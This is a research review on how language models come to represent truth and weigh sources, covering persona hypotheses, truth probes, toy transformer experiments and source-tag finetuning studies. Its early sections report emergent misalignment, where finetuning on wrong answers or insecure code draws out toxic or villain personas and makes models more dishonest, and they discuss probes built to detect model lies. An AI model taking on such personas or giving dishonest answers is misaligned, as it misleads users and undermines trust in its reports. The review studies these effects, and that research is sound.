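Their explanation closely resembles the persona hypothesis. During pretraining, the model learns characters who give bad advice. Finetuning on wrong answers strengthens such a character, because this makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss. The character's other traits are strengthened too.

But these characters differ from the untruthful sources that Joshi and colleagues have in mind. Villains and satirists give bad advice on purpose, unlike a health website that carelessly copies doses wrongly, which most readers would consider sincere. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though adding one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that models learn personas from pretraining and that finetuning can select them, but weak evidence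 that one of those personas groups together the web's sincere but unreliable sources.

Work on other models supports the link to pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening individual features. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the worry that researchers find such features only by looking at models that are already misaligned, by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned finetuning and comparing them with random directions as a control.

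Finetuning might partly damage the model instead of selecting a persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model can still keep personas apart when its assistant shifts towards harmful characters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual scores can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of capability. Across 8 models and 13 finetuning datasets, they found that models with similar overall scores can behave badly in very different ways.

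Researchers have also measured how finetuning on misaligned examples affects honesty, using MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when prompted neutrally. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), such finetuning made every model in its evaluation more dishonest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. MASK measures whether a model contradicts itself, so a lower score doesn't show that the model has come to favour unreliable sources.

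### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this explanation to AI assistants in general. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas.

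Their account predicts that training a model on an answer to a question will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In one experiment they describe, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38. The old names are evidence that the writer lives in the 19th century, when that number was correct. Training on bird names thus changed the model's answer about a different subject by changing the apparent source.

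Another experiment they cite is harder to explain any other way. When researchers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the prompts so that the user asks for it, the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. The code is the same, but someone who writes it unasked may be malicious, whereas someone who writes it on request is following instructions. What the model learns therefore depends on what the example implies about the writer.

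Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Features found in a base model usually still work after post-training, and an "Assistant Axis" that separates assistant-like characters from others exists before post-training. They warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The account is also hard to refute, because it can explain almost any strange behaviour as a failed attempt to portray a consistent character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, then answered that it was incorrect, then corrected itself. No ordinary character would do this, but Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent one and failed. They are unsure how complete the account is.

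This account of truthfulness is less specific than the hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues. It doesn't require accurate sources to share a persona, and the Assistant could be truthful because post-training rewards accurate answers. But it raises a question that matters for both accounts, which is whether a model playing a character with false beliefs has itself learned the correct facts. Similarly, a novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C may know better or may be mistaken too.

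### Whether role-play changes what a model represents as true

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, 10 of them real people such as Darwin. For each persona, they wrote false statements that people of the time believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and, on the same topics, false statements that the persona would have rejected. They made Llama 3.3 70B adopt each persona by prompting it, putting biographical facts in its context, or finetuning it on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment in the same model.

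They then measured three things. A linear probe trained on ordinary true and false statements gave each claim a score, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A challenge ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") tested whether the model would stand by the claim. A further question tested whether it would use the claim in its reasoning. These are the results for the three kinds of training:

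| Training | Change in probe score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompts and biographical facts also changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, a model finetuned to be Darwin asserts that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, it replies, still in character, that it is not a physicist and should not have spoken so confidently.

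This fits the arithmetic network, where both answers were available and the source determined which one the network output. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's representation of truth is just its representation of a truthful persona. If the two were the same, making the model play someone with false beliefs should have shifted the probe's output much further than it did. The model seems to represent what is true separately from what the character would say.

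Emergent misalignment looks different, although the comparison isn't entirely fair. The +0.28 figure is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, which moved the most, while neutral claims barely moved. One of the atrocity claims, that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities was "a perfectly reasonable logistical decision", is partly a moral judgment, whereas the claims about the aether are purely factual.

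Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the misaligned models. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements had rotated substantially, with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 to the original (1 would mean no change). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that steering the misaligned model with an honesty direction taken from the original model still made it more honest, and concludes that this direction had not rotated. The two studies used different finetuning data and different directions, so both may be right.

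All of this depends on whether the probes detect truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Half the answers were given in character as someone who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came under the same persona prompt. In further tests, all eight were sensitive to something other than truth, such as how likely an answer was or whether it followed instructions.

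Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, with examples where the true answer breaks an instruction. This probe separated true from false answers under role-play better than all the other probes, and it passed the further tests. This supports the view that a model playing a character still represents which claims are false.

However, von Klinski and colleagues define truth as what the default assistant would say. Like Sturgeon and colleagues, they used only post-trained models. The probes may therefore be detecting the Assistant's beliefs, which the model still represents while playing someone else. Running the same experiments on a base model, which has no default assistant, would better test whether pretraining alone produces a representation of truth that doesn't depend on who is speaking.

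## Why text prediction rewards tracking whether a passage is true

The pretraining loss doesn't directly depend on truth, so if a base model learns to represent which claims are true, pretraining must reward this indirectly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Their *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* is that in natural text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If this holds, a model that recognizes one claim as false can predict the rest of the passage better. For example, after a sentence calling the moon landing a hoax, it can give more probability to the claim that the Earth is flat.

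Joshi and colleagues rely on the same tendency, but they assume that truthful sources also share some feature, such as a style, that a model can recognize. Ravfogel and colleagues remove all such cues from their data, so a network can detect a falsehood only by comparing it with what it has memorized. A model would need to make the same kind of comparison to tell apart the two migraine websites described earlier.

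### How much the hidden bit saves

Each training example in their artificial data has four tokens:

subject 1, attribute 1, subject 2, attribute 2

Each sequence contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in the sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the list of A possible attributes. A single hidden bit, true or false, therefore determines how both attributes are chosen.

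Consider how well a model can predict the second attribute once it has memorized all the facts. If it ignores the hidden bit, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/A. If it knows the bit, it predicts the correct attribute with certainty in true sequences and spreads its probability evenly in false ones, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log A. As A grows, the difference between the two losses approaches the *binary entropy* of ρ:

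H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

With 512 attributes, an even spread costs log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The losses, in bits, are then approximately as follows:

| Share of true sequences | Model | Loss on true sequences | Loss on false sequences | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | ignores the bit | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| ρ = 0.5 | knows the bit | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| ρ = 0.99 | ignores the bit | 0.01 | 15.6 | 0.17 |
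| ρ = 0.99 | knows the bit | 0 | 9 | 0.09 |

Knowing whether a sequence is true saves an average of 1 bit per sequence when half the sequences are true, which is the maximum, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are true. In the second case, it saves 6.6 bits on each false sequence, but only one sequence in a hundred is false.

A model can use the first half of a sequence to infer whether the sequence is true or false. If it has memorized that the capital of France is Paris but the first attribute is "Rome", it can infer that the sequence is false and that the second attribute is probably wrong too.

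### How a small network computes it

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a network simple enough that they could interpret its weights directly. It has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far, and a normalization step, which rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length. Each token has its own coordinates in that vector.

After training, the network responds to a subject by adding its memorized attribute and subtracting the subject itself. It responds to an attribute by adding the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracting the attribute itself. When it averages over the first pair, these contributions combine into:

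−α₁ (subject) + α₂ (subject the observed attribute belongs to) + β₁ (memorized attribute) − β₂ (observed attribute)

All four coefficients are positive. If they all equal 1, "France, Paris" gives −France + France + Paris − Paris, which is zero. "France, Rome" gives −France + Italy + Paris − Rome, where nothing cancels and the length is 2. In general, the squared length is smaller for a true pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

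Normalization lets a linear probe detect this difference in length. Suppose the full vector also has a component of length 1 that is the same in every sequence. Normalization leaves that component at 1 after a true pair but shrinks it to about 0.45 after a false pair, because the total length is then √5. Any threshold between these two values separates true pairs from false ones.

Without normalization, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones in the simple network. The vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". The scores from any linear probe therefore have the same total for the two true pairs as for the two false ones, so both true pairs cannot score above a threshold while both false pairs score below it.

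Normalization also changes the network's prediction for the second attribute. After a true pair, the rest of the vector is relatively large, so the network strongly predicts the attribute it has memorized for the second subject. After a false pair, the scores are smaller, and the memorized attributes of the first and second subjects tie for the top score. So a false pair lowers the network's confidence in what it has memorized without making it favour any particular falsehood.

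### Facts first, truth later

In a second set of experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues also let the network learn its embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) and its attention pattern. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true sequences. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the network had memorized the facts, and it gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even in false sequences. The truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the network became less confident in false sequences. As in the simpler network, probes worked only on activations taken after normalization.

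The order makes sense because a network can't check a claim against a fact it hasn't memorized. The delay also grew with the share of true sequences, presumably because tracking truth then improves prediction less. The encoding still appeared when 99.9% of sequences were true, but not when all of them were. With no false sequences, the network learned to attend only to the current subject and ignore the first pair. This network therefore needed some false text in its training data to learn to represent truth, although the simpler network, whose attention was fixed, learned to do so from true sequences alone.

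They then repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences from CounterFact, a collection of facts such as where a person was born or what language they speak. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then paired each sentence with another that was also true or also false. They trained small transformers on these pairs, this time including the feed-forward layers that the earlier networks lacked. The same two phases appeared, and by the end of training a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly.

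This shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on four-token sequences. But Ravfogel and colleagues built the co-occurrence into the data themselves and made it perfect, so the result doesn't show that web text provides the same incentive. They also trained each network on only one kind of fact, and left open whether a truth encoding learned on birthplaces would work for languages.

### The same pattern in larger models

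Pythia-6.9B is a base model whose developers saved copies of it throughout training, so researchers can see when an ability appears. Ravfogel and colleagues gave these copies groups of four CounterFact statements in which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the fourth correctly, how well a probe could tell whether the first three were true or false, and how much more uncertain the model was after false statements. The probe's score is the *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

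| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

This is direct evidence that pretraining alone teaches a model to distinguish true passages from false ones, at least for simple facts. The evidence for the specific mechanism is weaker. All three measures start rising together, with no clear gap between memorization and truth encoding. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to new facts appearing throughout training. They also found no sign that normalization creates the separation in Pythia. The separation builds up gradually over many layers, so a large model may well compute it some other way.

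They used CounterFact sentences about which language a person speaks to test whether false context changes the answers of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but so does the possibility that the model just continues the pattern in its prompt, as models do with false worked examples.

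To test whether the truth encoding contributes to this effect, the researchers averaged the model's activations on true statements and on false ones, then subtracted the false average from the true one to get a truth direction. They added three times this difference to the activations at layer 11 while the model processed the test sentence and its context. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so it partly undid their effect. The direction therefore influences the model's output. Under the hypothesis, this would happen because the model treats the earlier sentences as true, but adding the direction could have raised the probability of correct answers in some other way.

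### How general the truth direction is

If a model uses a single hidden bit to track whether a passage is true, the same direction in its activations should separate true from false claims of many kinds. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions that separated true from false statements and transferred to new subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their results with those of a classifier given only the wording. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish-to-English word translations, the wording classifier was right 49% of the time, while the probes on a 13-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model were both right 97% of the time, so wording can't explain this transfer.

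Other transfers were much worse. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements about pairs of numbers and tested on "smaller than" statements were right 7% of the time on the smaller model and 55% on the larger model. At 7%, the probe had the answers almost exactly backwards. It may have learned to check whether the larger number came first, which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false.

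Negation causes a similar problem, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that it depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes got nearly all of the original statements right and nearly all of the negated ones wrong. In the middle layers they worked on both. For arithmetic and for statements that require counting, truth became detectable only in later layers. This suggests that probes on early layers can pick up surface features that correlate with truth in their training set, while later layers represent something closer to truth itself.

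*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of dataset made probes fail on medical questions, but a change of register left the truth direction largely intact. This is some evidence that models represent truth separately from style, although it covers only one field.

Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on several kinds of ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. So at least some of the general truth direction comes from pretraining, and post-training seems to make it less general.

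However, when they pushed a model along its most general truth direction, its answers got slightly worse, which did not happen with the narrower directions mentioned earlier. Ravfogel and colleagues' result on Llama 3 is compatible with this, because they tested their direction on the same dataset they took it from. There is therefore better evidence that models use narrow truth directions than that they use a single one covering all subjects.

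### Do false claims cluster in real text?

Part of the hypothesis is that false assertions cluster in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which annotators labelled each event by whether it happened. Of the 71,274 events labelled with certainty, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were spread at random, both events in a pair would be certain-false 0.044% of the time. Among pairs from the same document, both were certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often, and from this they conclude that false assertions do cluster.

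But a sentence can be accurate even when an event in it has this label. In *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) apply the label to an event that, according to the text, certainly did not happen. They told annotators to judge from the text alone and to look for words such as "prevent" and "cannot". In one of their examples, a driver braked but was unable to stop in time. "Stop" gets the label because the driver didn't stop.

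An accurate article about a failed coup would describe many events as not having happened, and a conspiracy theorist's confident account of a faked moon landing might describe none that way. The clustering therefore shows that some documents present more events than others as not having happened. Part of it may even come from an annotation rule that extends the label from an event that didn't happen to any event marked as its precondition, since linked events appear in the same document.

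The documents are also poorly suited to studying unreliable sources. MAVEN-FACT adds its labels to a collection from *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which was taken from the introductory sections of English Wikipedia articles, about a third of them on military conflicts. Ravfogel and colleagues mistakenly call the documents news articles. Even if the documents were correctly labeled true and false, one could learn little from them about how an encyclopedia differs from a conspiracy site.

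A better argument for the hypothesis needs no corpus. If sources differ in reliability and each document has one source, false claims must cluster within documents to some extent. In the earlier example of the encyclopedia (30% of the text, right 98% of the time) and the forum (70%, right 40%), 42.6% of all answers are false. Two independent answers would both be false about 18% of the time, but two answers from the same document are both false about 25% of the time (0.30 × 0.02² + 0.70 × 0.60²).

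So there is little doubt that false claims tend to appear together, but the saving depends on how strong that tendency is. In this example, knowing whether the first answer was true saves at most about 0.06 bits in predicting the second, compared with 0.98 bits if the two were always both true or both false, as in the artificial data. A model could become surer of its source over a long document, because there are more claims to check. To measure the real saving, researchers would need to check the claims in a large sample of web documents against outside evidence and count how often false ones appear together.

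### What "true" means in the toy model

Truth is also easier to learn from the artificial data than from the web. The correct attribute is the one that most often follows a given subject, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. False attributes are random, so no single one appears as often. If most of the training sequences gave Rome as the capital of France, the network would memorize Rome and treat a sequence with Paris as false.

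The hidden bit therefore tracks whether a passage agrees with what the network has seen most often. This could still help a model judge sources. A health website that copies dosages carelessly will contradict the many pages that give the right ones, and a model could detect this even if the site looks professional. But where most writers repeat a myth, the same mechanism would count against the few sources that correct it.

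The network uses a hidden bit, which encodes whether the claims so far have been accurate, to predict the rest of a sequence. This is source-conditional prediction, which doesn't amount to source-weighted learning. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test whether a network also learns less from the new claims in a passage it has classified as false.

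## Whether models learn more from sources that proved useful before

To test whether a source's record affects how much a model learns from it, researchers need to control that record, then give the model new claims that nothing else in its training data supports or contradicts. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, which is still the main evidence that models learn more from sources with better records.

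### Two tags with different records

They took 4,000 famous people from a public database and wrote six questions about each one, on gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. For nearly all of these people, they replaced the name with an *alias*, a random string that always stands for the same person. A *definition* links the alias to the name, and it begins with a tag that plays the role of the source:

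qwerty xyz Cleopatra

Here "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias. The tags are also random strings that change from run to run, so the model can't have learned to favor one of them during pretraining.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues finetuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages. In Stage 1, the model trained on definitions of aliases and questions about those aliases as separate examples. Each definition had one of two tags. One tag always marked correct definitions and the other always marked false ones. A definition with the first tag might identify xyz as Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" would be "Queen". A definition with the second tag might identify abc as Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who lived in the UK.

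In Stage 2, the model trained only on definitions, with new people and new aliases. The researchers then asked it questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it was true of the person named in the definition. These are the main groups:

| Stage | People | Tag on the definition | Does the definition fit the answers? | Questions in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | reliable | yes | yes |
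| 1 | 1,000 | unreliable | no | yes |
| 1 | 400 | no definition | – | yes |
| 2 | 320 | reliable | yes | no |
| 2 | 320 | unreliable | yes | no |
| 2 | 320 | never seen before | yes | no |

In Stage 2, definitions with the unreliable tag fit the answers just as well as those with the reliable tag, so a model that learned equally from both would score the same on both groups.

### The gap in what the model learned

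Over 20 runs, the model was more likely to answer in line with a new definition if the definition had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant.

Stage 2 gave the model no direct incentive to do this, because it included no questions on which trusting the right tag could lower the loss. The loss on the definitions was also practically identical for the two tags, but the model made more use of one set of definitions when it answered questions. Measuring only the loss on the definitions would not have revealed this difference.

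Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and some algorithms do it explicitly by searching for parameters from which further training is especially effective. Here ordinary finetuning had a similar result, though it wasn't designed to.

The gap was wider when the researchers tested the model more directly, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", although the model got fewer of these right overall. The gap also appeared when they trained on all the data in a single stage, and when they replaced the famous people with films, books and other creative works.

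Even in Stage 1, the model absorbed some false information from definitions with the unreliable tag. It was trained on five of the six questions about each alias, and the sixth was held back as a test. A correct definition improved its answers to the held-back questions, compared with aliases that had no definition. A wrong definition made its answers slightly worse, even though the five training answers contradicted it.

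### The tag with no record

Some of the Stage 2 definitions had a tag that the model had never seen. On the direct questions about names, the model did better on aliases with this new tag than on aliases with the reliable tag. This result doesn't fit the natural reading of the experiment. We might expect the model to learn less from definitions with the new tag than from those with the reliable tag, but more than from those with the unreliable one, as a person might with an unfamiliar newspaper.

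Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why. When they trained a model on all the data in a single stage, it learned more from data with the reliable tag than from data with the new one, so the order of training seems to matter.

The model still learned more from definitions with the reliable tag than from those with the unreliable tag, but on this test it learned no more from the reliable tag than from an unfamiliar one. Stage 1 may have made the model learn less from definitions with either familiar tag, especially the unreliable one. If so, "the model learns to discount bad sources" would be a better description than "the model learns to trust good ones". The difference matters for web text, where a model regularly comes across sources it has seen little of.

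### What makes the gap larger or smaller

The model can learn to treat the two tags differently even when the reliable tag is sometimes wrong. In one set of experiments, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made a share α of the reliable tag's Stage 1 definitions correct and the same share of the unreliable tag's definitions wrong. At α = 0.5 the tags carry no information, and the model treated them alike. The difference in how it treated them grew as α rose.

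At α = 0.95, the tag was misleading for 5% of the definitions. Among these, the model accepted wrong definitions with the reliable tag more readily than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had also trained on answers that showed which definitions were wrong. The tag's overall record influenced the model more than the evidence about the particular definition. If the same happens in pretraining, a model would tend to learn a good encyclopedia's rare mistakes along with the rest of its content.

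The effect was larger in larger models and became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. This makes sense because a model can only benefit from learning that xyz is Cleopatra if it already knows some facts about Cleopatra. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and in the larger models of GPT-Neo, an older open family. The evidence for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, is mixed. In the two-stage experiment, the effect was clear for famous people but absent for creative works.

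On the questions about names, the effect appeared only when the definition ended with the person's name, after the alias. This fits the *reversal curse*, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". If the definition reads "Cleopatra xyz", the model learns to produce the alias after the name, but the test requires it to produce the name after the alias. The way a source phrases its claims can therefore affect whether a model gives them extra weight.

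The effect doesn't depend on pretraining. It also appeared in a much smaller network trained from scratch on artificial data, in which each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99 and each question asked whether that number was in a list. The effect was weak but statistically very clear over 50 runs. With more training questions about each alias, the network's accuracy rose to as much as 99%, but correct definitions stopped making any difference because the network could work out each number from the questions alone. By analogy, a language model should rely little on any one source for facts that are all over the web, and more for facts that few documents mention.

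The effect also appears in image recognition. A network that reads grids of handwritten digits learned more from new examples with one pixel pattern along the top than from new examples with a different pattern, provided it had trained on at least 50 alias-and-answer pairs. So whatever the mechanism is, it isn't specific to language or to judging a speaker.

### Gradient alignment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which could both be at work. One concerns the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss on an example fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If the step size is η, training on a definition changes the loss on a related question by approximately

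change in question loss ≈ −η × (gradient of question · gradient of definition)

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the lengths are 2 and 3 and the step size is 0.01. If the cosine is 0.5, one step on the definition lowers the loss on the question by about 0.03. If it is 0.1, the loss falls by only 0.006. So the model gains more from a definition whose gradient is *aligned* with those of the related questions.

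The hypothesis is that Stage 1 aligns these gradients for the reliable tag but not for the unreliable one. Earlier theoretical work found that training on small random batches favours parameters for which the gradients of different examples vary little. Alignment does no harm when a definition is correct, because learning the definition also helps the model answer the questions, but it would make the answers worse when the definition is wrong. The alignment would then carry over to new definitions with the reliable tag.

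To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the gradients of a model that had only been through Stage 1, using people it had not yet trained on. The gradients of definitions and their matching questions were better aligned when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable tag, by both cosine and inner product.

This supports the hypothesis less than it might seem to. By the formula above, a larger inner product means that a small training step on the definition helps more with the question. That is nearly the same as the effect to be explained. The measurement shows that the difference already exists when Stage 2 begins, but not why Stage 1 produced it.

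The evidence on the cause is weaker. Larger batches shrank the effect, as expected if small-batch training is responsible, and it practically vanished when each batch contained the whole dataset. But accuracy also fell on every group of questions, so the model may just have learned less of everything. Small batches are supposed to reduce the variation between gradients, which depends on the squared distance between them. By that measure, the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag were no closer to those of their questions, and possibly further away. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to the longer gradients of definitions with the reliable tag. They conclude that alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but that its cause is unclear.

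### Selective retrieval and the failed probe

The other proposal, *selective retrieval*, is about how the model uses what it has stored. In Stage 1, the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and it learns to retrieve only those with the reliable tag because they help answer the questions. In Stage 2, it stores each new definition much like the older ones with the same tag, so it later retrieves only the new definitions with the reliable tag. On this account, the model learns both sets of definitions equally well and selects between them when answering a question.

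If that were right, the model's activations on a question about an alias should contain some information about the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from those activations, which tag had accompanied the alias's definition. With the standard word order (tag, alias, name), the probes did no better than guessing and could not detect whether the alias had a definition at all. When the researchers put the alias before the tag, the probes succeeded, presumably because the model had then learned to predict the tag from the alias.

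Implicit meta-learning occurred with both word orders. In a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov concludes that the model probably doesn't suppress the unreliable definitions at test time, and that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete as stated. The probe results don't refute the hypothesis, because a linear probe can miss information that a model encodes in a more complicated way. The paper also suggests a version in which the model retrieves only from where it stores definitions with the reliable tag, and gets noise for every other alias. If so, it is puzzling that the probes couldn't distinguish noise from a stored name.

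Activations can carry information about how a model learned a fact. *Fresh in memory* (2025) finetuned a model on several sets of similar questions about aliases for famous people, one set after another. The model's activations on new questions were arranged in the order in which it had trained on the sets. This order reflects when the model learned something rather than which source it learned from.

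A simpler explanation is that the model learned in Stage 1 to read one tag as "is" and the other as "is not", so it would have no reason to learn that qwe was Curie from a sentence it read as "qwe isn't Curie". Krasheninnikov objects that this would only account for how the model uses a tag in its context. The test questions contain no tags, so the meaning of the tag must have changed what the model learned from the definition. When the researchers skipped Stage 1 and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags, the model learned the names better from "is" sentences, but showed no such difference on questions about nationality and other attributes. Explicit negation had less influence than the simpler explanation would suggest, and work on documents marked as false raises the same problem for that explanation.

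*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the model as inferring the hypothesis that best explains its training data, in this case that one source is reliable. That description of the result is reasonable, but it doesn't identify what in the network makes the inference.

### Two outlets that contradict each other

In the experiments with aliases, the two tags never mark conflicting claims about the same person, whereas the CDC and InfoWars do make conflicting claims about the same vaccine. An experiment in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) is closer to the CDC and InfoWars case. It used 60 invented chatbots and two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. Each outlet described what every chatbot does, and the two descriptions always differed. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no outlet attached, which agreed with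 one outlet or the other.

They finetuned the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 on this data and asked it what the other 20 chatbots do. They varied TechNews's reliability, meaning the share of the 40 chatbots on which the unattributed text agreed with it. BusinessNews was right about the rest. These are the average results over five runs:

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
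|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The model learned both outlets' claims about the 20 chatbots from the same data, and no unattributed text showed which outlet was right. But the model still tended to give the answer of the outlet that had been right about other chatbots. This is the behaviour described at the start for two conflicting articles about a new drug.

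The numbers aren't comparable with those from the experiments with aliases, where the effect looks much smaller, because a mild preference can produce a score near 100% when a model gives only its most probable answer. TechNews was the more reliable outlet in every condition except the even split, where the model still matched it 60% of the time. GPT-3 may have had a slight preference for a technology outlet on a question about technology. Swapping the outlets' roles would have ruled this out.

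The test was also easy in that the model only had to recall a description. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-3 had to act on what it had learned. For example, after training on the statement that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, it had to answer in German when playing Pangolin. It succeeded at most 6% of the time after training on a single wording of each description, and 17% of the time when the data contained 300 paraphrases. Berglund and colleagues tried combining this task with outlets of different reliability, but the early results were inconclusive. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' questions fall between recall and this task in difficulty. To give xyz's nationality, a model has to combine the definition with what it knows about Cleopatra, and the gap between the tags appeared there too.

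Both experiments define reliability as agreement with other training text, which is the question-and-answer pairs in one and the unattributed descriptions in the other. A model could produce either result by learning which source tends to agree with text in the style of the test and extending that pattern to new subjects, as the arithmetic network did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make an unreliable source appear consistent with the rest of the data.

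### Repeated facts and junk

A marker can also help a model learn facts when no source contains errors. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how much knowledge a model can store, using biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. Nearly all of these details were drawn at random, so the model couldn't guess them and the researchers could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contain.

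They count the stored information in bits:

bits = N × log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N × log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)

N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details. The losses p₁ and p₂ are the model's total loss on a person's name and on their details, averaged over people and measured in natural-log units. A model that gives every combination of details equal probability has e^p₂ = S₀ and scores zero bits for them, while one that predicts the details perfectly has p₂ = 0 and scores log₂ S₀, about 47.6 bits per person.

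The *capacity ratio* is the number of bits of knowledge a model stores divided by its number of parameters. For example, perfect knowledge of 100,000 people comes to about 5.8 million bits, including the names, so a model with 2.9 million parameters that stored all of it would have a capacity ratio of 2. The limit was roughly 2 bits per parameter, which models reached when training presented each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words. With 100 presentations of each fact, they reached 1 bit per parameter.

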